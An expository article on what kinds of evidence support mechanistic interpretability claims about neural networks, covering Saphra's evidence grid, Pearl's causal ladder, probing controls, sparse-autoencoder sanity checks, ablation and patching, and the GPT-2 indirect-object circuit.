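# Standards of evidence for mechanistic claims about neural networks

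## What a mechanistic claim says and what kinds of evidence can support it

A mechanistic claim about a neural network is a statement that a particular part of the network does a particular job and so produces a particular behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's outputs by breaking down its internal computation, mainly produces claims of this kind. Researchers have made them about how language models copy text, recall facts, add numbers and refuse harmful requests. Some studies examine one trained network, others damage parts of it and observe which behaviours fail, and fewer train many networks or follow one during training. These designs support different conclusions, even when the papers describe their findings in the same words.

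### What is inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, arranged in stages called layers. For a language model, the input is a piece of text and the output is a probability for each word that might fill a given place. The network's weights are the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results of the calculations, which depend on the input.

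Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each word, and every layer reads from that list and adds its results to it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that this additive design makes transformers convenient to study, because a researcher can split the total into the contributions of individual components.

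One kind of component is the attention head, which moves information from one word to another. For the word at position $i$, a head computes an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every word $j$ in the text. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a list of numbers computed from word $j$. The weights are attractive to interpreters because their meaning is plain, as Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, observed: $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much word $j$ counts in the next representation of word $i$. Their subject was BERT, a language model from Google whose base version has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in all. BERT learned mainly by filling gaps. Its developers hid words in a large body of English text, and the network had to predict them, which makes it a masked language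 model.

A head's function develops during training rather than being programmed. The weights start out as random numbers. The network makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures the error. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss, changing a weight $w$ to $w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small step size. Training repeats these steps many thousands of times. Developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any moment, and a series of checkpoints records how the network's internal parts developed. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting weights. Repeating the run with another seed produces a sibling model, trained in the same way but with different weights.

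A researcher can read every weight in a neural network exactly, repeat any computation with an identical outcome and change any value at will, but none of this by itself shows what algorithm the network carries out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this a strange situation for a science.

### The parts of a claim

Philosophers of science define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that interpretability researchers should use the word in this sense. Under this definition, a mechanistic claim about a network needs a component, the role it plays, and the behaviour that results. A usable claim also needs a scope, meaning the models, inputs and conditions it covers.

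One mechanistic claim is that attention heads that track grammatical relations help a language model handle grammar. In the sentence "The bird builds ugly nests", the subject of "builds" is "bird" and its object is "nests". If a researcher hides "builds" and has the model predict it, a head that specialises in subjects would put its largest attention weight on "bird", and a head that specialises in objects would put its largest on "nests". *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) calls the tendency to form such heads syntactic attention structure (SAS).

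The component here is a group of heads. Other claims are about circuits or features. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one task together, and a feature is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept.

The role is harder to specify. "Help" might mean that the finished model uses these heads whenever it processes a sentence, or that it needed them at some point to learn grammar, whether or not it still uses them. Chen and colleagues stress that testing a finished model provides evidence only about present use.

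Even the claim about present use covers several distinct findings. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four of them: the behaviour suffers without the head, a researcher can read the relevant information from the head's activations, restoring those activations repairs the damage, and moving them into a different prompt carries the computation along. A head that only keeps general context available to the rest of the network could matter a great deal and contain readable information about grammar without tracking subjects, so the claim that a head "tracks subjects" means more than that the model does worse without it.

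Researchers often don't state the scope of a mechanistic claim. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint, so a sentence about "BERT" may describe one set of weights or every network that the same recipe would produce. Researchers who compare networks trained from the same recipe with different seeds have already decided to treat details peculiar to one seed as noise. The language is often unstated too, since many claims about "language models" rest on models of English. Barez and colleagues point out that if developers keep updating a model after release, a claim about its internals describes an earlier version.

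### Indicator and target

To test a claim, researchers have to replace its terms with measurements. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, calls the measure of internal structure the "indicator" and the measure of behaviour the "target".

For SAS the usual indicator is the unlabelled attachment score. Linguists annotate each word of a sentence with the word it depends on, so "ugly" is marked as depending on "nests", and "nests" on "builds". Researchers treat the word a head attends to most as that head's prediction of the grammatical partner. The score is the share of words for which the heads' predictions match the annotation. Chen and colleagues compute it on 1,000 annotated documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their target is accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one small respect, only one of which is acceptable English. "The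 birds build nests" and "The birds builds nests" would make such a pair. The model scores a point when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher likelihood.

A high attachment score and high accuracy on minimal pairs do not show that the two are connected. The attachment score measures how closely attention weights resemble a grammatical analysis, and a network could have this resemblance without using it. Saphra raised a related doubt about syntactic patterns in an earlier essay, *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). The words in "football match" belong together grammatically, but they also often occur together, so a network that tracked frequency could appear to track grammar. The target, accuracy on minimal pairs, is also a proxy for everything people mean by handling grammar. A study could instead use the model's overall loss on unseen text as its target, but it would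 then be testing a different claim.

### Saphra's grid

How researchers get their data affects what a study can establish about the link between indicator and target. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* (Saphra, 2024) classifies evidence by the study's design and the data's source. The design may be observational (researchers watch without interfering), correlational (they use natural variation across a population of models) or causal (they change the indicator themselves). The data may come from a finished model, which the essay calls atemporal evidence, or from a model's development. Together, these distinctions give six kinds of evidence. For the claim about grammar-following heads, a study of each kind would do the following:

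| Design | Finished model | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Take one trained model and check that it has grammar-following heads and also scores well on grammar. | Measure both at many checkpoints of a run and see whether the heads appear before, with or after the grammatical ability. |
| Correlational | Train many siblings from different seeds and see whether those with stronger SAS are better at grammar. | Save checkpoints for every sibling and see whether those that form the heads early also acquire grammar early. |
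| Causal | Switch the heads off in a trained model and compare the damage with that from switching off other heads. | Alter the training so that the heads form early, late or never, and see what happens to the grammatical ability. |

Saphra's essay gives no example for the correlational study of development; the one in the table simply applies the essay's definition.

Observing a finished model is the weakest of the six designs, because any two of a trained network's many properties will be found together in it. Comparing siblings provides stronger evidence. They share an architecture and training text, so neither can explain why one sibling has both more SAS and better grammar than another. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra argued that a correlation across many random starting points, with everything else held constant, makes a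 real link likely. However, a new seed changes every internal trait of the network at once, so some unmeasured trait could raise both scores.

Switching heads off removes that worry, since the researcher decides which heads go. But a head may have many connections to the rest of the network, so removing it can do damage unrelated to its supposed role. The developmental column adds information about order. If the heads are responsible for the grammatical ability, the ability should not appear before they do. Only a change to the training itself, however, tests whether the model needed the heads in order to learn.

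Some claims can be supported without a training history. Saphra conceded in The Gradient that a finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to some property, or that some information remains accessible inside the network. The claim that a certain attention head puts its largest weight on the subject of the verb is also of this kind. The demand for developmental evidence applies once someone claims that the head's behavior helps the model.

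### Pearl's causal ladder

An older scheme sorts questions instead of studies. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions on three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, describes them as seeing, doing and imagining. The note *3 layer causal hierarchy* gives the example of a person with a headache. Asking whether aspirin will cure it is a question about an intervention, but asking afterward whether the aspirin stopped it is a counterfactual question, because the answer depends on what would have happened to the same person without the pill.

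In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to language models. Here $h$ is the activity of the grammar-following heads and $y$ is a correct judgement on a sentence pair. The associational question is whether the model tends to be right when these heads attend strongly to grammatical partners, that is, whether $P(y \mid h)$ differs from $P(y)$. The interventional question is whether accuracy over a set of sentence pairs, now written $P(y \mid do(h))$, changes when a researcher forces the heads to another value. The counterfactual question is whether, if the heads had been silent, the model would have misjudged a particular pair that it in fact judged correctly.

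Pearl's rule is that answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one. In the example, short, common phrases might produce both tidy attention and correct judgements, so $P(y \mid h)$ could be high even if silencing the heads changed nothing.

The counterfactual rung is contentious for networks. A network is a deterministic function, so a researcher can run the same sentence again with the heads switched off and see how the output changes. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable, because they require a model of what stays fixed when one thing changes. Both points seem right, but they concern different questions. The second run shows what the edit does to that sentence, but not what would have happened if the model had lacked the grammatical information that the heads supposedly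 carry, since other components may carry it too. Even evidence at the right rung may not single out one explanation, a property called identifiability, because several different groups of heads might pass the same test.

### What the ladder leaves out

Pearl's ladder ranks questions by the kind of causal knowledge needed to answer them. The grid also records when in a model's life researchers collected their evidence. The grid's observational and correlational rows both belong on the ladder's association rung, and both of its causal cells belong on the intervention rung. The ladder alone therefore does not distinguish switching off heads in a finished model from preventing those heads from forming, although the first experiment concerns use and the second concerns learning. An author can mark this difference within Pearl's theory by including time in the variables, to separate $do(\text{heads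 off now})$ from $do(\text{heads never formed})$, but the grid requires the author to mark it.

The grid has no row for counterfactuals, so it cannot separate whether SAS matters to masked language models on average from whether this particular model would have learned grammar without it. The natural way to approach the second question would be to repeat one run with the same seed and a single change.

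### Predicting what nobody has tested

These distinctions matter partly because researchers want mechanistic claims to do more than sum up past experiments. Barez and colleagues list uses for which testing outputs is not enough, including finding intentions that a model's answers do not reveal, verifying that a capability is absent, and guaranteeing safety on inputs outside the test set. Two models can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, one by a general rule and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input. If grammar-following heads really carry a model's grammar, researchers should be able to use them to predict something about how the model handles sentences far longer than any in the benchmark, but not if the heads are a by-product of training.

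Biderman and colleagues want interpretability claims to work as scientific hypotheses that predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change the outcome. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly asks for falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and lists anticipating future failures as one of the benefits.

Others think this requirement is too strict or misdirected. A pragmatic school, associated with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, judges a method by its results on well-chosen practical tasks and does not require a true account of the mechanism. On that view, a steering technique that reliably prevents harmful answers is worth using, whatever its internal explanation. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task supports a conclusion about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations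 that would allow success on the task but failure in those situations.

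## Observing a single trained model

Many mechanistic claims start with a researcher running text or images through one trained network, recording the activations and searching them for a pattern. This design is the weakest in Saphra's grid, but it requires the fewest resources. It can produce convincing patterns where the network has learned nothing, so researchers have developed several controls for it.

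### How a recording becomes a claim

Attention weights are the easiest thing to record. Clark and colleagues ran annotated newspaper sentences through BERT and took the word given the largest weight by each head as its prediction of a word's grammatical partner. BERT splits about 8% of words into pieces, so they added up the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. For each grammatical relation, they compared the most accurate head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. One head picked the verb for a direct object 86.8% of the time, against 40.0% for the best fixed distance. Another picked the noun for words like "the" 94.3% of the time, against 51.7%. But for nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and always picking the next word scored 70.2%.

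A large attention weight can also matter very little. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention goes to a marker that separates passages. Clark and colleagues estimated how much a small change in those weights would alter the output, and found almost no effect. They suspect that a head attends to the marker when its usual function does not apply.

A probe uses activations instead of attention. The researcher freezes the network, collects the activation vector $h_i$ at one layer for each of many thousands of words, and labels each word with a property such as its part of speech. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from $h_i$. The simplest classifier is linear and predicts $\text{softmax}(Ah_i + b)$, where only $A$ and $b$ are trained. If the classifier does well on words held back from training, the researcher concludes that the layer encodes parts of speech.

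To interpret a single neuron, researchers usually run many sentences through the network, sort them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and read the top ten or so. If those sentences share a theme, the researchers claim that the neuron detects it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extend this to patterns spread over many neurons. An SAE learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

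where the $d_j$ are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the $z_j$ are zero for any given input. Each direction is a candidate feature. There are often tens of thousands of them, too many for people to read, so a language model does the labelling. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe the usual procedure. The language model receives passages in which the feature is active and writes a short description. It then sees further passages with certain words marked, and has to judge from the description whether the marks fall on words that activate the feature. Its success, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, becomes the feature's interpretability score.

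All of this evidence is on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, association. Joshi and colleagues discuss a probe that uses one layer's activations to predict whether a model will refuse a request. The probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Similarly, a good automatic label predicts when a feature will be active on new text but does not show what the feature does.

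### Information the model does not use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode only what their task requires. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the task used only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. They then probed for tense, using both past-tense and other sentences. In one of their architectures, the probe scored 82.79% on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.93% on a network trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

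Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63% and was again nearly equal for the two networks. An artificial task gave a similar result. The network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could tell which strings contained the "c" well above chance, though less well when the network was small. Spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep information they don't need.

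These experiments show that a network can encode a property that its task does not require. To find out which properties a model uses, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from BERT's final layer and measured how much worse it predicted words from the altered activations. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes on what remained until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

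A probe predicted whether a word began a phrase, with 85.12% accuracy, compared with 59.25% for always guessing the most common label. Removing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.00% before and 94.21% after. Removing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.65%. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy had no detectable relation to the damage from removal, although six is a small sample.

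The phrase result applies to the final layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also comes from a setting in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, so BERT may use that information a little in this setting. For grammatical relations, the method removes too much of the representation to be very informative. Deleting the 738 dimensions it selected, out of 768, reduced accuracy to 7.05%, but deleting 738 random dimensions also reduced it to 12.31%.

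Neuroscientists have also had to distinguish information that is present in the brain from information that the brain uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but that only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

### Comparison with an untrained network

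If a method finds the same structure in a network with random weights, the structure is not evidence of anything the network learned. A saliency map, for example, shades each pixel of an image by its influence on a classifier's answer. For the function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the influence of each input is its weight, so a map based on influence should change when the weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by randomising a trained image classifier's weights, all together, progressively or one layer at a time, and comparing the maps before and after. A review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as two methods whose maps did not depend on the weights.

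*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified the verdict on guided backpropagation by repeating the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for the random one. Whether a method passes this control can therefore depend on the images used.

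How far a probe on a trained model outperforms its baselines depends on the property being probed. Clark and colleagues trained a probe to recover full syntactic parses from BERT's attention weights and word vectors, and it identified the correct syntactic head for 77% of words. Accuracy fell to 30% when the attention came from a BERT with random weights except for its pretrained embeddings. A stronger baseline, which used only word vectors and the distance between words, reached 58%. The gap is much smaller for parts of speech, which can often be inferred from the word alone. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied ELMo, a language model older than BERT. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors.

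Heap and colleagues ran the same check on SAEs, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on copies with randomised weights, then automatically labelled 100 features from each SAE. The interpretability scores were similar in many settings. The scoring method could still give low scores, since they fell to about chance when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

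One explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words are absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves much of this structure. Features from the random models tended to be active on one word or a handful. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, which suggests that they represent something more abstract, but the standard score does not measure abstractness. The gap between trained and random models was wider in the smallest models. An earlier study of chess-playing networks, which Heap and colleagues discuss, found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The problem may therefore be worst for language, where a feature can get a good label just because it is active on a particular word.

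In 2026 the controls for SAEs became stricter. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one variant they fixed the dictionary directions at random values, in another they let the directions move only a limited way from random starting points, and in a third they fixed at random the weights that decide which inputs activate a feature. These handicapped SAEs did almost as well as normal ones on the usual benchmarks:

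| Benchmark | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model through its features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The table shows that an SAE can score well on these benchmarks without having learned its dictionary freely from the model. It does not prove that ordinary SAEs find nothing real, because the handicapped SAEs were only partly random and still learned something, and the interpretability comparison comes from a single run.

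Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the true features. Hu and colleagues note that separately trained SAEs also often differ in the individual features they learn.

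### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself a small learning machine, and with enough capacity it can learn the answers instead of reading them from the network. Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Nests" might always be tag 12 and "builds" always tag 31. No linguistic knowledge helps with such a task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

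$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, three probes for parts of speech were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in selectivity:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

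Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer contains the grammatical number of nouns, singular or plural, and tests two probes on 1,000 nouns. Probe A gets 960 right on the real task and 900 with random labels, so its selectivity is 96 − 90 = 6 points. Probe B gets 930 and 610 right, so its selectivity is 93 − 61 = 32 points. Probe B provides better evidence, even though Probe A is more accurate. Probe A could have learned nearly any division of the nouns into two groups, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the layer. If Probe B also scored 91% on an untrained network, the researcher could still conclude that the information is present, but not that training put it there.

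Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points versus 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes rely more on word identity in the first layer. On the untrained network, the probe was almost as accurate as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6 points.

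The control task also has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) probed a language model by prompting it, and found that this probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels cannot be present in the network's activations. This objection seems sound, because a layer that preserves the identity of each word also preserves any tag that depends only on the word, however arbitrary. Low selectivity is a reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the property is missing from the activations.

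Researchers still use the idea, and now tend to design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when copied into another run. Early states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than the control probes by an average of 0.284 on the 0-to-1 scale for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

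### Changing the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a neuron whose apparent meaning depended on the dataset. Of 164,246 questions from Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron in the same model responded most to historical events with dates. On novels, the sentences that activated it most fitted neither description.

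Two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it contained top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, so they were not just imagining patterns. However, they also both found one for 82% of random directions in activation space, which are not expected to have a meaning of their own. Across four datasets, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns.

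Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's representation space, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be similar and share a theme. In another dataset, the furthest sentences fall in a different part of the space and may share a different theme. A theme in the sentences that most activate a neuron describes that neuron only if it persists on other kinds of text. Even then, the researcher should check how often random directions produce equally persistent themes.

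### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found statistically significant responses in spots in the salmon's brain, because the analysis tested each of the scan's many small volumes without correcting for the number of tests.

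A researcher who tests $m$ components at significance level $\alpha$ should expect $m\alpha$ false findings if none of the components is related to the property being tested. For BERT's 144 attention heads and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is about seven. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is $1 - 0.95^{144}$, or more than 99.9%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of about 0.00035.

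In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT whose weights were all random. They looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. Several correlations were nominally significant, and a probe predicted the sentiment with better than trivial accuracy.

Correcting for multiple tests removes the spurious correlations, but not the cases where a probe really does beat chance on a random network. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, and words such as "awful" carry sentiment, so a probe can read sentiment from the activations although the network has learned nothing about it. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare their results with what the same method finds in randomised networks, as well as with chance. The test takes little compute.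 With $B$ randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. When they applied such a test to probing, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially. Researchers can test narrower claims by randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained checkpoint for comparison.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish errors that better statistics can fix from cases in which the measurement is sound but the claim is about something other than what was measured, as when a researcher reports that a concept is decodable and concludes that the network computes it. They also stress the problem of identifiability, which is that more recordings of the same kind will not distinguish between explanations that fit equally well.

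### What observation can support

Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their requirements because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. Observation is good at this. Reading attention requires no training, and a researcher can screen every head in BERT for dozens of relations with one pass over a set of annotated sentences. Clark and colleagues found their grammatical heads this way, and such heads had to be found before later researchers could intervene on them. Barez and colleagues credit the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 with a similar contribution, a large catalogue of the information present in model activations.

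With suitable controls, observation can also settle a claim about presence. BERT's 144 heads, each read in both directions, give 288 candidates for any grammatical relation, and picking the best of them inflates its score. But a lead of 46.8 points over the fixed-distance rule is far too large for this selection effect to explain, and it is safe to say that one head in this BERT usually puts its largest weight on the verb when it processes a direct object in English newspaper text. Clark and colleagues claimed little more. They wanted to know what the model had learned, and said such a head would interest them even if the model did not always use it. Presence may be enough for some practical purposes. For example, a probe that flags deception needs a signal that stays reliable on new inputs, whether or not the model acts on it.

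A probe's failure to find information is also informative, within limits. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can mean more than a positive one, and Elazar and colleagues reason that a model cannot use information it does not contain. But a probe can find only what its form allows. Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe for grammatical partners scored 89.0% on ELMo and a more flexible one scored 92.3%, and they concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some information about sentence structure.

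## Intervening on a trained model

A researcher who suspects that an attention head matters can change its output while the network runs and see whether the answer changes. This provides interventional evidence, the second rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, and rules out a hidden common cause as the explanation. The result is still hard to interpret because the rest of the network reacts to the change and a different replacement value can lead to a different conclusion.

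### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input. Suppose a number in a head's output is 7 on the sentence under study, averages 5 over similar sentences, and is 4 on a sentence picked at random. The three methods would replace the 7 with 0, 5 and 4.

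The methods also remove different information. If a head always outputs a name, but a different one for each sentence, zero ablation removes both the signal that a name should come next and the choice of name, while mean ablation over sentences with various names removes only the choice. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the reference inputs and keep what is constant. These two methods also keep activations closer to their usual range, whereas zero ablation may give later components a value they never received in training.

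Activation patching is the same operation as resample ablation, usually with a carefully matched second input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher saves one component's activation from that run and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Inserting activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original can break a correct answer, and patching in the other direction can restore it.

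Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing it. The researcher chooses a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, changes the activation $h$ at some layer to $h + \alpha v$, and measures how often the output has some property, such as being a refusal. If refusals become more common, adding $v$ at that layer and strength causes refusals. But the network may never produce such a large value along $v$ without steering, so the result is weaker evidence about how it normally produces refusals.

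### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if it produces the behaviour with the rest of the network ablated, and specific if removing it leaves other behaviours intact. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, an online guide to judging mechanistic claims, counts a component as necessary only if removing it does more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size. According to the guide, specificity needs its own test because removing a general bottleneck damages every behaviour, and a large enough chunk of a network is sufficient for almost anything.

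Researchers usually express sufficiency as a faithfulness score, which measures how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces when they ablate everything else:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit score} - \text{fully ablated score}}{\text{full model score} - \text{fully ablated score}}$$

Suppose a model has to choose between two names and is right 90% of the time. With every component ablated, its accuracy falls to chance, which is 50%. With only the circuit left intact, it is right 80% of the time. The circuit's faithfulness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75. Dividing the circuit's accuracy by the full model's would give 80/90 = 0.89, but it would also give 0.56 to a circuit that did no better than chance.

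The fully ablated score depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues tested whether a model could identify which of three sports a player was known for. Mean ablation of the whole model reduced accuracy to about 33%, which is chance. Resample ablation reduced it to 0%, because the inserted activations always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

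Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes one type of sentence, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, predicts each word from the words before it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task, partly because the answer is a single word and the sentences vary in controlled ways.

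A model gives each possible next word a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output at a time with what that head produced on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement reach only one destination, such as the final logits, a technique they called path patching. Three heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the right answer. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given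 name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then searched for the heads that control where these three attend, and for the heads that feed into those.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class of heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
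| Duplicate-token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
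| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

To test the circuit, they mean-ablated all other heads, using averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score. That percentage is a plain ratio, with no ablated baseline subtracted. The test also left intact the model's other main components, blocks of neurons known as MLP layers. Removing every MLP layer after the first made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are sufficient only in combination with the MLP layers.

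A circuit can also be faithful but incomplete. If a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one, either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. To test for this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two did when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between them, almost as large as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, but the random-set and whole-class tests showed that it was less complete.

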